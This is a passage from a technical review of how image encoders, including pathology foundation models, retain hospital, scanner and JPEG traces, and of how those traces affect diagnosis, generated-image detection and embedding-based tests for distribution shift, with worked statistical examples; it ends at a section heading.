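| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The similar results are encouraging, but Filiot and colleagues had not published their training method as of September 2026, so other researchers could not repeat their work. The SPECTRA scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each fine-tuned encoder to keep.

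After fine-tuning raised Phikon-v2's index, its embeddings grouped more by diagnosis and less by hospital. Filiot and colleagues clustered the model's embeddings of Camelyon tiles without labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the presence of cancer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. Before fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. Afterwards they scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

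Fine-tuning helped less with the older Phikon, which improved only from 0.48 to 0.63. On Camelyon alone, Phikon reached just 0.24, so the hospital still influenced the model's neighbours more than the diagnosis did.

### When the signature leads to a wrong diagnosis

A strong centre signature can be harmless. Hibou-L's index on Camelyon is 0.013, close to the worst possible score, yet in tests by Grisi and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier using its embeddings told tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy. Camelyon contains 5,100 tiles for each combination of hospital and diagnosis, so a tumour tile has plenty of tumour tiles from its own hospital nearby, and the classifier doesn't need to match tissue across hospitals. CONCH has the same accuracy with an index of 0.662, so accuracy on a balanced collection does not distinguish the two encoders.

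The signature becomes dangerous when diagnosis correlates with hospital in the training data and a new patient doesn't fit that pattern. Suppose hospital A sends 90 malignant and 10 benign slides, and hospital B sends 10 malignant and 90 benign ones. A classifier that recognises only the hospital, and labels every slide from A malignant and every slide from B benign, is right about 180 of the 200 slides. It is 90% accurate but misses all 10 malignant slides from hospital B.

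BIFOLD describes a real error in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues measured how the risk grows as the correlation between centre and diagnosis increases. They trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings, varying this correlation from none to complete while holding constant the training set size and the total number of cases from each centre and with each diagnosis. They then tested the classifiers on balanced data. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three tile collections. The rank correlations were weaker, from 0.64 to 0.85, on centres that had not contributed to the training data, because new centres introduce other difficulties.

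A similar test compared four whole-slide encoders on prostate biopsies from two centres. Averaged over all strengths of the link, the classifier built on Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5% of its accuracy above chance, and the one built on MOOZY lost 6.5%. The same flaw in the training data can therefore reduce accuracy much more with one encoder than with another.

Weaker links also matter. De Jong and colleagues looked at tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type, and traced the misleading neighbours to their centres. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Logistic regression, which can learn to ignore coordinates, also tended to fail on the tiles where the centre had misled the nearest-neighbour classifier. This suggests that training a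 classifier does not fully remove the centre's influence, although some of those tiles may be hard for any method.

Collecting the same mix of diagnoses from every hospital would break the link between a hospital's signature and the diagnosis, but real hospitals treat different patients. A specialist cancer centre sees more malignant cases, so its signature helps predict the diagnosis as long as referral patterns stay the same. De Jong and colleagues argue that this makes the signature hard to remove afterwards without also removing some medical information.

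A scanner can affect a diagnosis even without a misleading link in the training data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled study in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. The models ranked the slides about equally well on each scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted. If doctors order treatment above a fixed probability, this shift can change the decision for a patient near the threshold.

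The effect on diagnosis is sometimes mild. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) varied the stain and the scanner under controlled conditions for soft-tissue tumours, which are rare and diverse. Several foundation models, including Virchow and a version of UNI, performed fairly well, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

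## Why encoders keep low-level traces, and how they can be removed

Nobody designs an image encoder to record JPEG settings or camera models. Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders pick up these traces as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the training label without being what the label is about. The argument has three premises:

1. In the training data, capture and processing settings vary with content.
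2. Networks learn the traces of those settings more easily than they learn to recognise objects.
3. Training rewards only a lower error, so a network keeps any cue that helps.

The first premise is plausible because camera settings vary with a picture's subject. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, aperture tends to differ between pictures with captions about weddings and those with captions about eyewear, and exposure time tends to differ between those about birds and those about kitchens. Processing probably varies with content too, since a shop may save all its product photographs at one JPEG quality and a bird-watching forum may use another.

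Stojnić and colleagues base the second premise mainly on earlier research in which networks preferred a simple cue to a more informative but more complex one. Testing the third premise requires experiments that change only the link between settings and content during training.

### How closely settings follow content

Stojnić and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

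V = √( χ² / (n · (min(r, c) − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, r the number of content categories and c the number of settings. The statistic χ² is the sum of (O − E)²/E over every combination of category and setting, where O is the number of images with that combination and E is the number expected if content and settings were unrelated.

Suppose a collection holds 100 cats and 100 trucks. Sixty of the cats and 40 of the trucks have JPEG quality 75, and the rest have quality 95. If class and quality were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 50 images. Each actual count differs from 50 by 10, so χ² = 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2.

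| Collection | Content label | Settings | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 categories) | Category | JPEG quality and chroma subsampling | 0.047 |
| ImageNet-21k (about 21,800 categories) | Category | JPEG quality and chroma subsampling | 0.067 |
| LAION, sample of 6.4 million images with Exif tags | Caption topic | Camera make, aperture, exposure time and ISO | 0.255 |

The LAION figure concerns different settings, so it isn't comparable with the other two. Unless Stojnić and colleagues corrected for chance, the ImageNet figures overstate the association, because V is above zero even when there is none. If categories outnumber settings, chance alone gives a V of about √((r − 1)/n), where r is the number of categories and n is the number of images. That is roughly 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Even allowing for this, the association is stronger in ImageNet-21k.

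Stojnić and colleagues also compared ready-made encoders of four architectures, with versions trained on each collection. Linear probes recovered more about the settings from the ImageNet-21k versions, and the settings interfered more with recognition in those versions. But ImageNet-21k also has more pictures and finer categories, and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison can't establish that the correlation is the cause.

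### Tying JPEG settings to categories

Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the correlation themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining 11 quality levels from 75 to 95 with either full-size or reduced colour channels, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k category. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. This makes V close to p. With only two settings, for example, a p of 20% would produce the 60–40 split of the cats and trucks.

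About 45 categories share each setting. Even at p = 100%, a network can't identify a picture's category from the setting alone, but it can rule out more than 95% of the categories.

Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each of seven values of p and found the following:

| Measure | Change as p increased |
|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy for JPEG setting | Rose, from close to chance at p = 0 |
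| Linear probe accuracy for resizing, camera make and aperture | Rose |
| Distraction score (how far a shared setting sways nearest-neighbour answers) | Rose |
| Recognition accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Barely changed at first, then fell |
| Recognition accuracy on test pictures with the same link between setting and category | Rose |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the networks used the setting as well as encoding it, because the two sets of test pictures show the same objects and differ only in compression.

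The probe for JPEG setting did worse at p = 0 than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that natural correlations in that dataset had made the network trained on it sensitive to compression. Another possible reason is that recompressing the training pictures at random settings, which covers older traces with new ones that predict nothing, teaches a network to ignore compression. Recompression can't explain the rise from p = 0 upwards, because all seven versions were recompressed.

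The pattern also appeared in two vision transformers, and in a version of the experiment that tied categories to 13 degrees of resizing. In another version, Stojnić and colleagues tied some categories completely to a setting and left the rest random, which had a stronger effect than loosely tying all categories. A real collection could contain such categories, for example if all its pictures of a rare bird came from one photographer.

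These experiments show that a correlation can cause sensitivity. They are weaker evidence of how much of the sensitivity in public encoders comes from such correlations, because the natural correlation in ImageNet is well below even p = 20%.

A correlation between JPEG settings and image categories may not fully explain why encoders keep JPEG traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures of the ImageNet categories generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved at the same high JPEG quality, so the setting could not predict the category. A linear probe still recovered JPEG settings 29.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a network trained on the original photographs and 16.7% for guessing. The distraction score for resizing was 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the network trained on photographs.

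Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator imitates the traces in its training photographs, along with their links to content. The result would also make sense if networks kept some low-level information even when no shortcut made it useful, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Camera settings and captions

The shortcut explanation should also hold for encoders that learn from captions. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of LAION, still have Exif tags. Stojnić and colleagues used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics and treated each combination of camera make, aperture, exposure time and ISO as one label. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images:

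| Subset | How they chose the images | V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker link | Made topics equally common within each combination of settings | 0.166 |
| Baseline | Sampled at random | 0.255 |
| Stronger link | Kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination | 0.396 |

They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's training loss. The stronger link made camera type interfere more with search, while linear probes showed no clear pattern. The weaker link tended to reduce the interference. Content recognition was best after training on the weaker link and worst after training on the stronger one. Two other architectures behaved similarly.

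This experiment is closer to real conditions than the one with JPEG settings, because it starts from a natural correlation and strengthens or weakens it. It is also less controlled, since selecting images by topic changes what the subsets show, and that might explain part of the difference in recognition. However, Stojnić and colleagues checked that the most common topics were largely the same in all three subsets.

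### Where in the network the trace disappears

Stojnić and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of each of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers to find out where networks lose the traces. They tested three networks. One was trained on the original ImageNet, one on the original with extra augmentations, and one on the version with a strong link between JPEG setting and category.

In all three networks, probes recovered the settings well after only two blocks and better after the third. Probe accuracy then fell in the deeper blocks of the network trained on the original ImageNet. It kept rising in the network trained with the JPEG link, even for resizing, which had no artificial link to the categories. Extra augmentations lowered accuracy.

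Early layers respond to the fine local patterns that a network needs to detect edges and textures. Compression and resizing alter these patterns, which supports the premise that their traces are easy to learn. Training has the most influence on later layers, where the network can discard the traces or build on them.

Later blocks can't restore lost information, so the continued rise means that they made the trace easier to recover with a weighted sum. The fall in the other network could mean that the trace was lost or only that it became harder to recover this way, since a nonlinear probe might still have found some of it.

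### Weak augmentation as a second cause

Ramos and colleagues had earlier proposed a different cause, namely that contrastive vision-language encoders train with much weaker augmentation than self-supervised ones. To test this, they trained a CLIP-type vision transformer on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs, with and without DINOv2's colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion. They did this both from scratch and from an encoder already trained on LAION.

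The augmentations greatly reduced both what linear probes could recover about processing and how much processing interfered with recognition. They also reduced the camera traces, but less and inconsistently.

The two explanations are compatible. A correlation in the training data can make a trace useful for the training task, and augmentation can remove the trace before the network learns to use it. Blur weakens the fine patterns that JPEG compression and sharpening change, and greyscale conversion removes the colour channels that chroma subsampling degrades. A network gains less from learning a shortcut that often fails during training. In the experiments so far, changing the correlation under the same augmentation changed the network's sensitivity to these traces, and so did changing the augmentation on the same data.

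SigLIP's embeddings carry relatively little information about JPEG compression, even though it trains without heavy augmentation. Its training data may have weaker correlations, but the data is private, so outsiders can't check. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot pinpoint the source of the traces in released encoders.

Self-supervised encoders train without labels or captions that the settings could help predict, which removes the main incentive to keep traces of those settings. A weaker incentive remains in methods that match two views of the same picture. Both views come from one file, so they share a camera and a compression history that many other pictures in the batch do not. Any trace that survives the augmentations therefore helps to match them. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is why encoders such as DINOv2 are less sensitive to the settings but not invariant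 to them, though they did not test it directly.

### Removing traces during training

The most direct remedy is more data augmentation. Stojnić and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 recipe that already used RandAugment, a standard set of random image alterations. Leaving out any one of them usually made the network more sensitive to traces. Adding blur made it much less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on acquisition traces. Adding colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion together greatly reduced sensitivity to both kinds of trace.

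The drawback is having to retrain the encoder, which most users of CLIP or similar models cannot do.

### Removing traces from a finished encoder

Stojnić and colleagues' second remedy leaves the encoder frozen and adds one linear layer, f, that turns each embedding x into a new vector of the same length. Training pits this layer against a linear classifier, h, that tries to name the JPEG setting:

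1. Recompress ImageNet pictures at various JPEG settings and compute their embeddings.
2. Hold f fixed and train h to predict the setting from f(x).
3. Hold h fixed and train f to defeat it while staying close to the original embeddings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.

In step 3, f minimises the sum of three terms over N pictures:

- −(α/N) Σᵢ log σ(f(xᵢ) · xᵢ / τ)
- −(β/N²) Σᵢⱼ log(1 − σ(f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ) / τ)), over pairs of different pictures with the same JPEG setting
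- (γ/N) Σᵢ KL(uniform ‖ h(f(xᵢ)))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ sets how steep the mapping is. The term with α keeps each new vector close to the old one. The term with β pushes apart the vectors of pictures that share a setting, so that the setting no longer makes them similar. The term with γ measures how far the classifier's predicted probabilities are from an even spread, and it is zero when the classifier can only guess. The weights α, β and γ were 40, 20 and 1.

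The layer f starts out passing embeddings through unchanged. In the imaginary strong encoder's embeddings, the second number depends on JPEG quality, and f could learn to multiply that number by almost zero. It has to suppress the information in some such way, because if it only rotated the embeddings, a newly trained linear probe could reverse the rotation without losing accuracy.

Both remedies worked on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, and they worked better together:

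| Measure | Neither | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: JPEG setting | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% | 16.7% |
| Probe: resizing | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| Probe: camera make | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Probe: aperture | 11.9% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
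| Distraction by resizing (points) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Distraction by camera type (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | – |
| Recognition accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% | – |

With both remedies, JPEG compression almost stopped interfering with recognition, but the probe for JPEG setting still scored 8 points above chance. That may be good enough for improving search results, but not for guaranteeing that an embedding reveals nothing about the camera, especially as Stojnić and colleagues checked only with linear probes.

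The layer was trained only on JPEG labels, but it also weakened traces of resizing and camera make. This suggests that the traces partly share directions in the embedding. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on visible shortcuts, in which suppressing one cue made networks rely more on others. The effect was uneven across traces, however, and probe accuracy for aperture fell by only half a point.

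Each remedy lowered this network's recognition accuracy by about one point, and both together lowered it by 1.7 points. On seven kinds of released encoder, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, the linear layer kept accuracy the same or raised it slightly. The layer's simplicity seems to help. With a linear layer, dropping the term that preserves the original embedding made little difference to recognition, but the term became crucial when Stojnić and colleagues used a small nonlinear network instead.

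### Accuracy on unusual pictures

If traces are a shortcut, removing them should help most on pictures where the shortcut no longer works. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on three collections that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For the ResNet-50, extra augmentation improved accuracy on all of them:

| Collection | Without extra augmentation | With colour jitter, blur and greyscale |
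|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 26.4% | 30.0% |

The gains may have little to do with camera or compression traces. A network trained on greyscale pictures has to rely less on colour, which should help with sketches regardless of those traces.

The linear layer is a fairer test because it is never trained on greyscale or blurred pictures. It improved accuracy in many cases, sometimes considerably. The contrastive vision-language encoders and the supervised ConvNeXt had been the most sensitive to traces, and they gained the most, as the shortcut explanation predicts. For less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, the layer sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because it had little harmful information to remove and discarded useful information instead. It therefore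 makes sense to measure an encoder's distraction score before adding such a layer.

### What removal might cost

Some users need the traces, such as an operator who wants to notice a change of camera, or perhaps an investigator who wants to identify generated images.

Stojnić and colleagues tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could detect generated images. A network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy over a range of generators, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Networks trained on images whose JPEG setting was strongly or completely linked to their category did noticeably better. They conclude that sensitivity to traces partly explains why some encoders are good at detection.

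However, these networks may have been detecting compression. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that real photographs are usually JPEG files, while people often save generated pictures in a lossless format. A network that had learned to distinguish 22 JPEG settings could exploit this difference. Stojnić and colleagues do not report equalising the formats, so their result is weak evidence that the networks recognised anything about image generation itself.

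### The inpainting-exchange experiment

Equal compression doesn't remove every confound. Nebioglu and colleagues studied inpainting, in which software replaces a chosen part of a photograph with generated content. Most current tools compress the whole photograph into a code with an autoencoder, change the part of the code for that region, and decode the result. Decoding slightly changes pixels everywhere, including outside the edit, so a detector can succeed by using these changes instead of the generated content.

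To test for this, Nebioglu and colleagues copied the original pixels back into each inpainted image everywhere outside the edit. They built 30,000 sets of three images (the real photograph, the inpainted version and this exchanged version) and put them all through the same JPEG steps. The inpainted and exchanged versions contain the same generated content.

| Detector | Accuracy, inpainted | Accuracy, exchanged |
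|---|---|---|
| DDA, designed to avoid dataset bias | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free, designed to avoid dataset bias | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Corvi2023, frequency-based | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| C2P-CLIP, adapted from CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% |
| CLIP 10+, a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| UnivFD, a linear probe on frozen CLIP embeddings | 55.2% | 55.0% |

Most detectors fell to near chance (50%). When Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder without editing them, Corvi2023 labelled 91% as generated, so it was mainly detecting traces left by the decoder.

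The table provides weaker evidence about frozen embeddings. UnivFD barely changed, but it performed near chance from the start, so its score had little room to fall. The rankings produced by CLIP 10+ and a related version, CLIP 10, are more informative. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector scores a random altered picture higher than a random real one. Both versions had an AUC of about 0.84 on inpainted pictures, but on exchanged ones it fell to 0.67 for CLIP 10+ and 0.61 for CLIP 10. CLIP's embeddings evidently carry a trace of the decoder, and these detectors used it.

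### Do frozen embeddings depend on such traces?

Other studies seem to point the opposite way. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on frozen encoders, using pictures from one generator. When tested on real photographs that had been passed through an autoencoder, the probes on Perception Encoder labelled at most 17% as generated, and those on DINOv3 at most 8%. They call the encoders essentially blind to the artefact the autoencoder leaves.

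That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed threshold can miss a difference that the embedding contains. In Nebioglu and colleagues' tests, CLIP 10 labelled only 12% of inpainted pictures as generated, even though it usually ranked them above real photographs. The low detection rates show that the probes' decisions rarely depend on the decoder's trace, not that the trace is missing from the embeddings.

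Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, offer better evidence about what the probes do use. They trained linear probes on a version of the GenImage collection from which other researchers had removed known biases. The AUC, averaged over ten generators, was 0.849 for OpenCLIP, 0.969 for MetaCLIP 2 and 0.988 for the largest DINOv3. The DINOv3 detector remained fairly accurate after JPEG compression at quality 55. Passing real photographs through an autoencoder raised its false-alarm rate only from 2.1% to 4.5%.

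To find the cue itself, they then took 1,000 real photographs and used a diffusion model to turn each one partly into noise and rebuild it. With a moderate amount of noise, the rebuilt picture was almost identical to the original, but the detectors' scores already moved towards "generated", which a change of content can't explain.

Cozzolino and colleagues next combined coarse patterns from one version of a picture with fine patterns from the other. The detectors tended to classify the result as generated when the coarse patterns came from the rebuilt version and the fine ones from the real photograph, and as real when the sources were swapped. The cue is therefore a low-level property, but mostly a coarser one than the fine ripples that JPEG compression removes. They tested only two versions of Stable Diffusion, so other generators may leave different cues.

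*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) describes the same ability in terms of distance. Real photographs form a compact cluster in CLIP's embedding space, and most generated images lie outside it. This is compatible with a coarse low-level cue, since the positions of the embeddings don't show which pixels produced them.

Zhou and colleagues also attribute the success of recent encoders to their training data, which probably included many generated pictures. MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder matched generated pictures with "AI generated", while the original CLIP matched them with words such as "portrait". The newer encoders could have learned this association directly from captions on the web.

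Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of DINOv3, which learns without captions, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. On the difficult Chameleon collection, probes on the web version identified 89.5% of generated pictures, while probes on the satellite version identified only 12.1%. But the satellite version had seen no everyday photographs at all, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on generated pictures. Such training also doesn't fully explain the results for SigLIP 2. Its probe reached 94.5% on GenImage, although the model did not match generated pictures with the phrase "AI generated" and Zhou and colleagues think its training data predates most such pictures.

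Probe scores are also an imperfect guide to what an encoder has learned about generated images. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that Perception Encoder's embeddings separated real from generated pictures more clearly than DINOv3's. But a linear probe on Perception Encoder averaged 84.8% on nine collections of pictures from everyday use, compared with 94.3% for one on DINOv3.

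DINOv3's success gives some reason to think that removing compression and camera traces would not ruin detection, because self-supervised encoders carry the fewest of these traces. This evidence is indirect, since the sensitivity measurements covered DINOv2, not DINOv3. Stojnić and colleagues compared detectors built on networks with and without an artificial shortcut, but did not report how well detection worked after adding their linear layer. Measuring this on pictures with matched compression would show how much detection ability the layer removes.

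## How a shift is detected from embeddings

When a hospital replaces a scanner, or a website starts saving uploads at a lower JPEG quality, the embeddings of new images can change even though the images show the same kinds of things. A monitor can look for such a change by comparing the new embeddings with those of a reference set of images known to be acceptable. The comparison needs no labels for the new images, but it must distinguish a small change from the ordinary variation between images.

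### Kinds of shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its label, such as a diagnosis. The reference images follow a distribution p(x, y) and the current images follow q(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between the two. The main kinds differ in which part of the distribution changes:

- In a covariate shift, the images change but a given image still implies the same label, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x).
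- In a prevalence shift, also called label shift, a label becomes more or less common but its images look as before, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y).
- In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy z produces different images, so q(x|z) ≠ p(x|z). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses this formula to separate a new scanner from a new population of patients, in which p(z) changes.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. Suppose that share rises to 5% in winter, and that in both seasons a cloudy patch appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 4% of the others. This is a prevalence shift, because p(x|y) stays the same. But p(y|x) changes a great deal, since the share of patients with a patch who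 have pneumonia rises from 2% to 51%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift with p(y|x) held fixed. This must be a slip, since the paper's own method relies on p(x|y) staying the same.

Now suppose pneumonia stays at 0.1% and the hospital buys a scanner with stronger contrast. The same lungs now produce a different image, which is an acquisition shift. Researchers usually treat this as a kind of covariate shift, but that is only an approximation, because if healthy tissue on the new scanner looks like diseased tissue on the old one, the same image no longer implies the same diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) instead lists scanner differences under "conditional shift", a change in p(x|y).

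A monitor that receives only images can test whether p(x) = q(x), and both the winter outbreak and the new scanner change p(x). *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) explains that in an experiment removing images of one class, the test detects the change in labels through its effect on the images. An alarm therefore doesn't identify the kind of shift. If doctors change only their criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the images stay the same and no test on embeddings can detect the change.

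### One image or many

Detecting a change in a stream of images requires a different test from detecting a single unusual image. In *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift-detection methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) warn that their tests compare whole distributions and cannot decide whether a given image belongs to the original distribution. The two kinds of test differ greatly in their sensitivity to subtle shifts.

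Suppose a new compression setting raises one coordinate of the embedding by 0.2 standard deviations on average. Differences in content make that coordinate vary by a full standard deviation from picture to picture, so a single high value means little. The AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier, is the chance that a random new image has a higher value than a random reference image. The difference between two such values has mean 0.2 and standard deviation √2, so

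AUROC = Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Guessing gives 0.50.

Averages vary much less than single values. The average over n images has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the difference between the averages of two groups of n has one of √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 further out, at 2.80 standard deviations. Solving 0.2/√(2/n) = 2.80 gives

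n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393 images per group.

Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, give a one-sided version of this formula. The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Images needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Shift of 0.2 standard deviations | 393 per group |
| The same, and the operator knows the value can only rise | 310 per group |
| The same shift, with a practically unlimited reference set | 197 new images |
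| Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 per group |
| Shift of 0.2 in only a tenth of the new images | About 39,000 per group |

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, that the coordinate varies as much after the change as before, and, most importantly, that the operator knows in advance which coordinate to watch. The coordinate can also be a weighted sum, such as the output of a linear probe for JPEG quality. An operator who doesn't know which coordinate to watch has to search for it, which reduces the test's statistical power.

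Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared scoring single images with testing windows of images on a much larger shift. They trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on another. Six methods for scoring single images separated the two collections with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, but collecting a window delays the alarm.

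### Maximum mean discrepancy

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) turned maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, into a test. The idea is that if the new images come from the same distribution as the reference images, a new image should be as similar to a reference image as two reference images are to each other.

A function called a kernel measures the similarity. Rabanser and colleagues use

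k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. For m reference embeddings xᵢ and n new ones x′ⱼ, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

In words, it is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average between them.

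If the width σ is too small, every image resembles only itself and all three averages are near 0, while if it is too large, all images seem alike and the averages are near 1. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between all the images in both groups, which avoids both extremes but may not be the best choice for a particular shift.

Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate, with values 0, 1 and 2 for the reference images and 3, 4 and 5 for the new ones. The median of the 15 pairwise distances is 2, so σ = 2. The similarity is 0.607 for values that differ by 1, 0.135 for a difference of 2, 0.011 for a difference of 3, and almost 0 for larger differences.

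1. Within the reference set, the average similarity is (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135)/3 = 0.450.
2. Within the new set, it is also 0.450.
3. Between the sets, the nine similarities average 0.101.
4. MMD² is therefore 0.450 + 0.450 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.70.

To judge whether 0.70 is large, the program runs a permutation test. It pools the six values, splits them into two groups of three in other ways, and recalculates MMD² each time. If nothing has changed, the result for the original grouping should not stand out from the others. For example, putting 0, 2 and 4 in one group and 1, 3 and 5 in the other gives −0.50. The unbiased estimate can be negative, even though a squared distance can't, because it leaves out each image's similarity to itself.

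There are 20 ways to split the six values into two groups of three, and only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.70. The p-value, the share of splits at least as extreme as the observed one, is 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three images per group, so the test can't reach significance at the 5% level and raise an alarm, even though the groups don't overlap at all. With four images per group, an alarm is possible because there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 = 0.03.

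With hundreds of images, the program tries a random selection of the ways to split them into two groups. If T of B splits give a value at least as large as the observed one, Kübler and colleagues use p = (T + 1)/(B + 1), so 19 out of 999 gives 0.02. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its stated level.

With a kernel of this shape, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so given enough data the test can detect any change in the distribution of embeddings. But the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images. Comparing 500 new images with 2,000 reference images involves about 3.1 million pairs. Randomly regrouping the images for the permutation test adds less work than it might seem to. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) explains that the program can reuse the same table of similarities and only average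 different blocks of it.

Other methods save more time. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version of the test that needs no shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses about a factor of √2 in power. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shuffles only the reference embeddings, 1,000 times, to set a threshold for later windows.

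### Testing one coordinate at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares single numbers, so a monitor runs it separately on each coordinate:

1. For every value z, calculate the share of reference images and the share of new images whose coordinate is at most z.
2. Find the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of reference images but only 45% of new ones are at or below some z, and no other z gives a bigger difference, the gap is 0.15.
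3. Convert the gap into a p-value, using the known distribution of gaps between samples from the same source.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value over all K coordinates is below α/K, where α is the overall significance level.

The division by K is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, 100 tests at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms on unchanged data. The correction is valid however the coordinates depend on one another, but it makes each test much stricter. In the comparison of averages above, detecting a shift of 0.2 in one coordinate requires 393 images per group if only that coordinate is tested, about 800 if 32 coordinates are tested, and about 1,170 if 768 are tested.

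The KS test is sensitive to changes in spread and shape as well as in the average. It takes little compute because it mostly involves sorting. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) cites CheXstray, a monitoring system for chest X-rays that applies the test to image features, the model's outputs and the scanner's metadata.

Testing each coordinate separately can't detect a change that affects only how the coordinates relate to one another. With the tangled encoder imagined earlier, the two coordinates are equal at JPEG quality 95 and different at quality 75. But if half the images are cats and half are trucks, each coordinate is 0 for half the images and 10 for the other half at both settings. The coordinate-wise tests therefore miss the change no matter how many images they use, while MMD can detect it.

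### Testing the deployed model's outputs

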